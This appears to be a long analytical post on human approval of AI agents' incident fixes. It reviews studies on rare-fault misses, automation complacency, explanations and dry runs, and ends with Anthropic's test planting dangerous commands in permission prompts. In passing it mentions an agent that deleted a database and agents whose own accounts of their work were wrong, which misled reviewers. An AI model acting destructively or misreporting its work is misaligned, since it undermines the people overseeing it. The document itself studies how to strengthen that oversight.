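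| Proposals that are faulty | Cost of approving a faulty one, compared with denying a sound one | Faulty proposals missed | Sound proposals denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 16% | 16% |
| 2% | Equal | 83% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10 times | 2% | 56% |
| 2% | 10 times | 42% | 4% |

In the last row, even an ideal approver misses 42% of faults, so a low catch rate doesn't prove carelessness. With the threshold that suits a 50% fault rate, this approver would catch nearly every fault but deny about 220 sound proposals a month. Only higher sensitivity can reduce both kinds of error, and it depends partly on the information in the proposal.

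Real approvers don't know p, and what they lose from a bad decision differs from what the company loses. A wrong approval may deprive customers of an hour of service, while a denial at 4 a.m. may give the engineer an hour of manual work. An engineer who weighs those two hours equally would behave like the approver in the second row, even if the company would prefer the fourth.

The theory also assumes that the approver has looked at the evidence. If they haven't read the proposal, d′ is zero and no threshold can separate good fixes from bad ones.

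### Whether misses are hasty key presses

Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that people often see the rare target but have already pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to search for tools among toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Half of them could press Escape during the next display to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction | Tools missed, correction allowed |
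|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before they corrected anything, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, about the same share as the first group. They evidently knew about many of their mistakes, since 94% of their corrections fixed misses.

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect on errors when people can correct them. That is a strong conclusion to draw from ten people who each saw 20 of the rarest tools, and their miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%. In later experiments with harder searches, neither a chance to correct an answer nor a request to confirm it removed the effect, according to Chen and Howe (2016) in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

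Hasty presses seem most likely where people decide quickly. The volunteers took less than three seconds per display on average, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. An engineer deciding on a fix could work at either speed. After thirty routine approvals, someone might press Approve and notice the word "production" half a second later. If the agent waited a few seconds before acting, that person could cancel. The delay wouldn't help an engineer who never noticed the word or didn't realise that it mattered.

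### Radiologists, baggage screeners and malicious emails

Even trained people with real responsibility can miss more problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, so half the cases in that session showed cancer.

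The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the later session, when cancer was common. They had overlooked 15 cancers in the clinic, and all six readers found seven of these in the later session. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%, though that difference could be due to chance.

Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists knew in the second session that they were in a study, which may have made them look harder. Evans and colleagues instead expected them to be more motivated in the clinic, where they thought they were examining real patients. A change of criterion also doesn't seem to explain all of the results. The formula for sensitivity gives a d′ of about 1.8 in the study session and 1.4 in the clinic, so the radiologists were probably also worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue when cancers were rare.

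The miss rate in the clinic was at the top of the 20–30% range that researchers estimate for cancer screening in general. Wolfe infers that rarity might cause perhaps half of those misses. The same review reports similar effects in specialists who read cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport screeners. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because its task was easy. An obviously dangerous command might also be easy to notice, even if such commands were rare.

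A particular kind of fault can be much rarer than faults in general. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* uses millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the example team, a fault that rare would turn up less than once every seven weeks. An approver could be good at spotting an unnecessary restart, which they see every week, and still miss a rarer fault, such as a command that uses an outdated state file. A single catch rate for both faults would hide this difference.

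All of these tasks are visual, whereas an approver mostly reads and reasons, so spotting malicious emails is a closer comparison. In a simulated clerical job, participants handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, and cyberattacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each person saw only about three attacks at that rate, so the experiment needed many participants to measure the success rate well. The result implies that a filter that blocks most attacks makes people worse at spotting those that get past it.

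### What people learn from the results

The effect depends partly on feedback about whether each answer was right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) asked people whether individual dots, ranging from purple to blue, were blue. After 200 dots, the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10% without warning. People who got feedback after each answer became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue, while those who got none became more willing.

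Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they keep answering "no" and compensate by answering "yes" more often. People with feedback, they suggest, learn that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious about answering "yes".

This reversal doesn't seem to carry over fully to search tasks. In experiments on road hazards and abnormal blood cells, withholding feedback removed the shift towards "no" but didn't reliably reverse it (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). In other searches, the low-prevalence effect appeared without feedback, as it did for Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers.

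Approvers get lopsided feedback. The alert clears within minutes when they approve a sound restart, but they may never learn that denying a faulty proposal prevented an outage. An incomplete fix can be just as reassuring as a sound one, as the restart of prod-api was. Given this evidence, experience at an approval gate would probably make people more willing to approve. Telling engineers about the bad fixes they stopped might counteract some of this effect, though none of these experiments tested it.

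### Supervising a machine that is nearly always right

Unlike people doing a visual search, who rely only on their own eyes, people at an approval gate have a recommendation from an agent that has already investigated. Aviation researchers began studying this arrangement long before language models existed. They call it complacency when people check an automated system too rarely because it usually works.

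Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do several flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes failed to deal with a malfunction, and the volunteers were supposed to notice and step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. People with the constant system caught about a third of its failures, while people with the variable system caught about four-fifths. This difference appeared within about 20 minutes. When people had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the failures under either system.

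Both findings are worrying for operations teams. Vendors try to make their agents consistently reliable, and an on-call engineer during an outage also has to answer colleagues and update customers. An agent that took over some of those other tasks might improve approval decisions more than one that wrote better proposals.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both forms of automation bias, omission and commission. Students flew a simulated mission, some with an automated aid and some without. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students using the aid missed the problem about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without one. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

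The first of those results is easy to overlook at an approval gate, because the engineer can only approve or deny what the agent proposes. If the agent investigates the wrong service and proposes nothing for the right one, there is no faulty proposal to deny, and a catch rate doesn't count the failure.

In a review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency and automation bias both involve attention, and that complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for it. They found both in experts as well as novices. Practice didn't eliminate complacency, and training, instructions and having two people decide together didn't reliably prevent automation bias. Telling engineers to read every proposal carefully is therefore unlikely to be enough.

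These experiments used flight simulations, and the participants had much less at stake than an engineer whose company is losing sales. An engineer can also question an agent about its reasoning, which a volunteer couldn't do with a 1990s warning system. That may help, depending on whether the engineer asks and how good the agent's answer is.

### Checking what a language model wrote

Experiments in medicine suggest that people miss many errors in language models' work too. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to review AI-drafted replies to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). That rate is higher than the 14% of Anthropic's testers who refused a planted command, but well below the 60% assumed for a fairly careful approver in the example team.

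The physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, which is partly encouraging because faulty incident fixes often leave something out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested language models as reviewers and found them especially bad at noticing omissions. Five kinds of remedy failed to make them usable for that purpose. If a team has an AI reviewer screen fixes before the engineer sees them, omissions could therefore make up a larger share of the faults that remain.

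Such errors can be about as rare as the faulty proposals in the example. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study in which language models' clinical summaries contained invented material in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. It also describes an appeal in which a lawyer had filed citations to nonexistent court cases and the trial court had relied on them in its order, neither having caught the error. A lawyer can check whether a case exists in a minute or two, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain the failure. Like an incident report, this account doesn't show how often people catch such errors.

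None of this separates the effect of rarity from that of trusting the machine. An experiment to do so would have to vary the error rate and measure how much people check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) has such a design, but its reviewer is an AI model rather than a person. Another model drafts a short financial brief on three companies, and the experimenters leave it correct or insert one wrong figure. The reviewing model can look up the companies' accounts only one line at a time, so the number of lookups measures how thoroughly it checks. A similar experiment with on-call engineers could vary the agent's fault rate and count the graphs and logs they open.

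### When a better agent does more harm

If approvers miss a larger share of a better agent's faults, the improvement can seem self-defeating, but that conclusion requires further assumptions. The number of faulty proposals that get through is

faults approved = number of proposals × share faulty × share missed

Suppose the example team's agent used to make faulty proposals 10% of the time and has improved to 2%. Fleck and Mitroff measured miss rates of 19% at 10% prevalence and 31% at 2% prevalence, and the next table uses those rates, though engineers may miss more or fewer faults. The damage per fault is invented.

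| | Proposals a month | Faulty | Faults approved | Damage per fault | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 400 | 40 | 7.6 | 10 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Better agent, same work | 400 | 8 | 2.5 | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Better agent, four times the work | 1,600 | 32 | 9.9 | 10 minutes | 99 minutes |
| Better agent, worse faults | 400 | 8 | 2.5 | 60 minutes | 149 minutes |

If nothing else changes, total damage falls by two-thirds even though approvers miss a larger share of the faults. Rarity alone would cancel out the improvement only if the miss rate rose fivefold, from 19% to 95%. In the experiment with tools in X-ray-like pictures, the miss rate rose only about fourfold even though prevalence fell to a fiftieth.

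Damage rises in the third row because the team gives its better agent more work, which is a normal response. The fourth row, where the agent has stopped making simple mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to undo, is also plausible. An agent that no longer names the wrong server might still misread which other servers depend on the one it names, and that fault can spread. With these figures, total damage increases if the volume of work multiplied by the average damage per fault more than triples.

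A team that initially caught almost every fault could let slightly more through after switching to a more reliable agent. If approvers had missed only 5% of the old agent's faults, two would have got through each month. If complacency then raised the miss rate to 31%, about 2.5 of the new agent's faults would get through each month. No experiment described here found such a steep rise over that range of prevalence, but the large gap found by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suggests that dependence on a machine could add to the effect of rarity.

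The table also gives a rough value for the approval gate. Without any review, the better agent's eight faults would cause 80 minutes of damage a month, about as much as the old agent caused with review. Approvers who miss 31% of the faults still prevent 55 of those minutes. But they prevent damage less often per hour of reviewing than they did with the old agent, so removing the gate becomes more tempting.

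### Bursts of frequent targets

Most attempts to cure the low-prevalence effect have failed. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including pairing up searchers and making people slow down. Only short bursts of frequent targets helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In the method Chen and Howe describe, participants searched 1,000 X-ray images of bags, 2% of which contained a weapon, and got no feedback. The researchers interspersed ten blocks of 40 images in which half the bags contained a weapon and participants learned whether they had been right.

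Participants then missed rare weapons no more often than frequent ones, but they raised more false alarms. The bursts had moved the threshold (see the earlier table) and left sensitivity about the same. For approvals, that could mean catching more faulty fixes but also denying more sound ones, which is worthwhile only if a faulty fix does enough more harm than a delayed sound one. Two later studies, with airport screeners and readers of cervical cancer tests, found that bursts also improved sensitivity.

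The benefit lasts only a few dozen searches. An airport screener checks that many bags in minutes, but the example team takes several days to receive that many proposals. These experiments don't show whether the benefit fades with the number of decisions or with time. If it fades overnight, an on-call engineer would need a short drill with known bad fixes during every shift.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, repeated the experiment with 102 students, who looked for a T among Ls. Scattering the extra targets through the task worked as well as putting them in a burst, and neither method noticeably increased false alarms. That is better than the 2007 result, possibly because a T, unlike most faulty fixes, is easy to recognise once someone looks straight at it.

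The students improved only at finding what the researchers had added. In a second experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os. When all the extra targets were Ts, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at objects resembling the frequent extra target and didn't search more thoroughly overall, which may explain the result. Planting faulty proposals in an approval queue would likewise make faults appear more common. But if the team planted only commands aimed at the wrong server, engineers might get better at checking server names and nothing else.

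### Second reviewers, rewards and other remedies

Requiring more reviewers is a more familiar safeguard, and AWS's example runbook requires three approvals. If three approvers each caught 60% of faults independently, together they would catch 94%. But people tend to miss the same targets. In the 2007 experiments, two searchers did no better than the more accurate of the pair would have done alone. Becker and colleagues, however, cite another study in which a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect. When all three approvers see the same summary from the same agent, their errors are probably far from independent.

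Chen and Howe wanted to use the second reviewer's time better. One person checked each image instead of two, and used the time saved to examine extra images that all contained a target, which raised the overall prevalence to 44%. In their second experiment, with simulated tumours, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms. The method wasn't convincingly better than double screening for the same amount of work, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The experiment had only seven pairs of initial observers, so it could have been too small to detect a modest advantage.

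*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that offering a larger reward for a rare target reduced the effect. An employer could reward engineers for catching faulty proposals, though the reward would have to avoid encouraging needless denials during an outage. Researchers have also reduced the effect by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. A company would struggle to keep up this deception with its own engineers, who can check the logs and would then have good reason to distrust its feedback.

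Another idea is to change the question. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, people picked the object that most resembled a target instead of saying whether a target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. An approval prompt could similarly ask the engineer to name the most likely problem with the proposal. But somebody still has to decide whether that problem is serious enough to deny the fix, and when other researchers added this kind of second step to the search task, the effect came back.

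## Experiments on what a proposal shows its approver

Changing what a proposal shows could make approvers more sensitive, meaning better at telling faulty fixes from sound ones, or it could just make the agent more convincing. These effects are easy to confuse when the agent is usually right. In the example team, 392 of the 400 monthly proposals are sound. Suppose an approver catches 60% of the faulty ones but wrongly denies 20 sound ones, and a new layout then persuades the approver to accept everything. The number of correct decisions rises from about 377 to 392, even though every faulty fix now goes through. The most useful experiments therefore report separately what people did when the machine was wrong.

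### Explanations make wrong answers convincing too

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people use an AI's help to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. They picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that nobody could do best by always following it. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words from the review or a short argument for the answer.

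Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate when shown only the AI's confidence and 88% accurate when also shown an explanation. But on beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation did about 5 points better. Most of the AI's mistakes there were easy for people to spot unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from them to rely on the AI less. Participants found out after every review whether they had been right, but approvers of incident fixes often don't get that feedback.

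Newer experiments also suggest that explanations generally help little. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither text nor visual explanations significantly improved people's ability to follow the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports modest gains from explanations in decisions about tutoring, but novices still relied too heavily on wrong advice, and people spent longer on tasks with the AI's help.

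The evidence in Microsoft's prod-api example (high memory use, no recent release and a restart that had worked before) is an explanation of this persuasive kind. All three findings could be true even if a restart was the wrong fix, so an engineer could confirm each of them and still approve a bad proposal.

### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. In their clearest example, an AI answers that there is a way through a maze. A person would have to solve the maze to check that answer, but if the AI also draws the path, they only have to check whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a review don't help a person verify the answer in this way, because they only show what influenced the AI.

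Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from published experiments. In five, people could use the explanation to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair also did better in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three they did so without explanations too. Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known, so an explanation that had helped people may have looked easier to check.

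If the argument is right, a team should ask what an engineer can verify in the time available. An engineer can see from a graph in seconds that an app slowed down one minute after a release. Establishing that the release caused the slowdown takes much longer, and nobody can verify in advance that the app will still be healthy next week. A proposal that gives the times of the release and the slowdown and links to the graph is therefore more useful than one that calls the release "the likely cause", even though the second sounds more like a diagnosis.

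### Judging before seeing the recommendation

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes between helping people understand how reliable an AI is and getting them to consider the evidence. The best-known experiment on the second approach is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI recommended a replacement, but a quarter of the time it missed that ingredient.

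Some participants saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Recommendation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
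|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Wrong advice did serious harm, and forcing people to think reversed a little under half of it. The 27% is an average over the three designs, so it doesn't measure how well deciding first works by itself.

Forcing didn't improve accuracy over all questions, which suggests that it made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that people were right about 72% of the time in those cases with an immediate recommendation and 67% with forcing. That gap is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, whether forcing helps overall depends on how often the AI errs. In 1,000 proposals of which 2% are faulty, the same effects would produce about four more correct decisions on faulty proposals and 49 fewer on sound ones. A team would want to reserve forcing for fixes that could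 do severe harm.

An approval gate could show the engineer the graphs and require a choice between a restart, a rollback, extra capacity and no action before displaying the agent's recommendation. If the engineer's choice differed from the recommendation, that would be a reason to look again. But someone who has just woken up would have to do part of the diagnosis that the agent was supposed to take over, and a tired engineer could pick any option to get to the next screen.

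### Eight things a proposal could include

Vendors and researchers recommend including many items in an approval request, but few have tested whether these items help people reject a bad request. The table covers eight candidate items.

| Item | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Exact command and target | Tested: volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests |
| Predicted effect | Tested together with a linked history: a further benefit is likely but uncertain |
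| Dry-run result | Recommended only, and an experiment on software tests gives reason for caution |
| Evidence with links | Tested in small studies: people found errors faster but hardly more often |
| Evidence against the diagnosis | Tested outside operations: some benefit |
| Confidence | Tested outside operations: no clear benefit of its own |
| Alternatives considered | Tested outside operations: little benefit when the AI is wrong |
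| Rollback steps | Recommended only, though practitioners want to know whether they can undo an action |

Elastic, which sells search and monitoring software, gives some of the most specific advice. In *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, it says a request should start with the decision, then give the supporting data, the target, the expected effect and the "blast radius" (how much the action could affect). The request should end with what happens if the engineer declines or does nothing.

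Elastic's own sample request proposes clearing a cache of outdated prices on one server and gives the number of matching errors in the last 30 minutes as evidence. The search counts only errors that already contain the words "stale pricing cache", so the count can confirm that the errors are happening but can't test the diagnosis. Elastic warns against reading the number as a claim about the cause. The sample also leaves out what happens if the engineer declines.

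### The exact action and its effect

In the most relevant experiment, by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's requests to send files, change permissions and so on. Besides the short description and the linked history, the researchers tested two designs in between. The last column shows sensitivity, d′, calculated from the pooled decisions.

| What participants saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | d′ |
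|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s | 1.3 |
| Exact action added | 43% | 90% | 23 s | 1.5 |
| User's restriction and full log added | 33% | 88% | 39 s | 1.6 |
| Same facts, linked, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 s | 1.8 |

Participants with more information denied more requests of both kinds, but the rise in d′ suggests that they also got better at telling the two apart. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising the same facts around their effect may have helped further, but the estimated difference ranged from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where participants approved 7 of 30 requests with either design.

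If these rates applied to the example team, moving from the short description to the fullest design would block two or three more faulty fixes a month and about 23 more sound ones. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so engineers who see one faulty proposal in fifty would probably deny fewer of both kinds.

It also matters who writes the text the approver reads. Hossain and colleagues took the exact action from a record kept by separate software rather than from the agent's account. Their design also rechecks the action if it changes after the person has reviewed it. The statement of the combined effect depends on that record being complete. In tests without participants, the software detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 64% when part of the record was missing. The researchers haven't yet tested whether people notice when the statement is wrong.

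### When a passed check isn't enough

A dry run shows what a command would change without changing anything. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Google requires every system its agents act on to support dry runs, so that reviewers can predict what a command will do and how far any damage could spread. They don't report whether reviewers catch more faults as a result. The benefit seems obvious for commands that delete things, such as the one that removed Grigorev's database.

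For other faults, a successful dry run could falsely reassure the approver. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied the closely related problem of false reassurance from passing software tests. They asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

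Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond running the required checks, but often they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would not have revealed it, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

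In 35 tasks, participants' tests produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those the participants didn't realise what it meant. More experienced programmers did better, but the most advanced group fixed only 57% of the defects.

A dry run of a restart has the same limits. It might confirm that the app exists and that the agent has permission to restart it, but it can't show whether memory will fill up again. A green tick beside "Dry run passed" would hide that gap. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software should show what a passed check establishes and which requirements remain untested, although they didn't test this. A restart proposal could include a line such as "Dry run: three servers would restart. Not tested: whether memory use stays down."

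Google also separates the agent that writes code from the agent that defines its tests. This separation is sensible for dry runs too, because an agent that has misunderstood an incident could otherwise design the dry run around the same misunderstanding.

### Links and the cost of detail

If a short prompt leaves out too much, one solution is to show everything the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tried this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Participants could see text and screenshots for every step, but only three of the six noticed the estimate. Most of the 12 people in the study found the full record too long or repetitive.

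The researchers then tried three summaries of the record. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to its sources, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to judge the process as a whole, but an error in a single step is hard to see.

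In a final study, 12 new participants used a screen that combined the requirements and assumptions with links to the relevant text and screenshots. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 of 48 with the ordinary record. When they found an error, they took 230 seconds, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence in it higher, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The screen marked requirements with green ticks based on the agent's own account, even where that account was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence.

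Links seem worth including in a proposal because they save time, but there is no good evidence yet that they raise the catch rate. The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

More detail adds fairly little time to approvals. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the fullest design took 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description, which adds up to less than two hours for 400 proposals a month. The mental effort may be a bigger problem. Participants rated their workload at about 43 out of 100 with the fullest design and 27 with the short description. Nobody has shown that engineers would still read the longer version after several weeks.

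### Doubts, alternatives and confidence

An agent could also give reasons its diagnosis might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when they saw reasons the AI might be mistaken than when they saw only reasons in its favour. This seems one of the more promising things to include in a proposed incident fix, because engineers often have to choose between several plausible causes.

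Listing alternatives may do little to help approvers catch an AI's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They became much more accurate on the questions the AI had got right, but not significantly more accurate on the ones it had got wrong. That imbalance didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. An approval prompt could similarly ask a factual question, such as which servers have high memory use, before showing the recommendation.

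Google records the signals its agents used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons and their confidence. However, one of its tools gives the on-call engineer a single credible lead with suggested steps for verifying it. *JustDiag!* (2026) instead presents a diagnostic tool that shows evidence, alternatives and uncertainty, but still warns that too much trust in automated diagnosis could spread errors.

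A confidence figure takes up little space, and in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people did as well with the figure alone as with the figure and an explanation. Some used a rule of thumb, such as accepting any answer above 85%. That works only if the figure is reliable. If an agent attaches "90% confident" to every proposal, the figure doesn't help the engineer tell good proposals from bad ones, even if the agent is right nine times out of ten. Before showing confidence figures, a team should compare them with the results of past fixes.

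Rollback steps are popular, and the software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. Knowing how to undo a fix doesn't help an engineer see that it is wrong, but it reduces the harm of approving a faulty one, so by the earlier formula for β the engineer can reasonably approve the fix on weaker evidence. This assumes the rollback works. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when many changes have gone live in quick succession, returning to an older version can remove security patches and important bug fixes.

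### Approving a plan or each step

Current agents usually finish the whole task and then let the user inspect the result, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025). Checking afterwards is too late for a fix that could take down a live service, so the engineer has to approve either the plan or its individual steps.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) compared editing an assistant's plan with checking and correcting each of its actions. In the study, 248 people used the assistant for simulated everyday tasks. Some could do only one of these, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The results depended on where the fault was.

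In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step. Of the people who could edit the plan, 10% to 13% got the right result. Nobody else did, whether or not they checked the actions. In a travel task, the plan was correct but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, while editing the plan made no difference.

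People also made correct plans worse. The assistant set an alarm successfully 95% of the time without human involvement, and 75% of the time when people could edit its plan but not check its actions. Neither editing the plan nor checking the actions made people better at knowing when to trust the assistant.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, a very weak model by current standards, and participants could rewrite its work, not just approve or deny it. Still, the results suggest that approving a plan won't protect against mistakes in carrying it out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly found that people accept wrong answers because the process looks reasonable.

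Google's engineers argue that line-by-line code review leads to fatigue and rubber-stamping, and that people should review designs, intent and policies instead. Claude Code users reject far more plans (39%) than single commands, although that doesn't prove that they catch more faults. As a compromise for incidents, an engineer could approve the plan once, and the agent could stop again before any step that is irreversible or differs from what it predicted. For example, the agent might predict that a plan to move traffic, restart a server and move the traffic back will affect one server. If the dry run then listed six, the engineer would get a second request with a specific reason to read it. This would take fewer prompts than approving every step, but no experiment described here has tested it.

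### A restart prompt rewritten

Azure's App Service runs web applications. In an example from Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent reports that app-service-prod is running slowly because of high memory usage. It proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and lets the engineer choose Approve or Deny.

The prompt names the action and the target and predicts one effect, which is more than many prompts do. But an engineer who sees only this text can't check:

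- how high memory use is, what is normal, and when it began to rise
- whether memory is causing the slowness, or something else is, such as the database
- how many servers would restart, and whether they would all do so at once
- how many customers would be affected by the downtime
- whether a smaller action would work
- how long the app can safely wait
- what the agent will do if the restart doesn't help

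A version of the proposal with these details might look like this. The figures are invented, and the time is 14:50.

In an example proposal, an agent asks to restart the production service app-service-prod with `az webapp restart --name app-service-prod --resource-group shop-prod`. It explains that responses have slowed from 0.3 to 2.1 seconds since 13:10, while memory on servers 1 and 2 has risen from 60% to 90%, and it links to graphs of both by server. As evidence against a restart, it notes that server 3 is just as slow but its memory is steady at 58%. All three servers would restart together, and at 20 requests a second, 600 to 1,200 requests would fail. The approver could instead restart only server 1, and the others would take its traffic. If the approver denies the restart, servers 1 and 2 will run out of memory at about 15:25. A restart can't be undone, and if responses still take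 over 0.5 seconds five minutes afterwards, the agent will stop and page the approver.

Most people could read this in about 40 seconds and look at the linked graphs in another 15 or 20. The graphs let them check both the reason and the objection, much as the drawn path lets someone check the maze. If high memory fully explained the slowness, server 3 should be fast. It is slow too, so all three servers may be waiting for the same slow database. In that case, a full restart would cause an outage without fixing the problem.

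The engineer also knows that memory will run out in about 35 minutes. The engineer could sensibly deny the full restart, ask for only server 1 to be restarted, and look at the database in the meantime. Microsoft's original prompt could describe the same incident, but it would give the engineer no reason to do any of this.

The "Against" line is the most valuable and the one an agent is most likely to leave out if its instructions only ask it to justify the fix. It would be safer for separate software to attach every server's graphs to every restart proposal, whatever the agent believes. Software should also fill in the command and the number of servers, as in the design by Hossain and colleagues.

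The rewritten proposal has no confidence figure because the team in the example has no record to compare it with. It also omits the dry run, which would add little for a restart. For a command that deletes things, the dry run's list of what would be deleted should come near the top.

The order of the lines is open to dispute. Elastic recommends starting with the decision, as this version does, which suits an engineer who has little time. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues supports showing the graphs first and the proposed restart only after the engineer has formed a view. The quicker layout is probably good enough for a restart that causes a minute of downtime, but an extra half-minute of thought would be worthwhile before deleting a production database.

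## Tests that plant faulty proposals

A team that adds graphs and objections to its restart prompts can test whether its engineers now catch more bad restarts by putting harmless proposals that look faulty in the queue and counting how often engineers deny them. The approval log doesn't show this, because nobody has marked which of the real proposals were faulty. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, and many companies send their staff fake phishing emails.

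### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired its 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it called a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

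Anthropic gives the totals and the number of disagreements, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. With so many testers, the margin of error for their rate is only about two percentage points either way.

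Putting a tester behind the classifier as a second check would also have added very little, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so the ones it let through were apparently harder for people too.

### How much of the result is fatigue

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Improvement in the agent can't explain this drop, as it might explain a rising approval rate, because testers should have refused every one of these commands.

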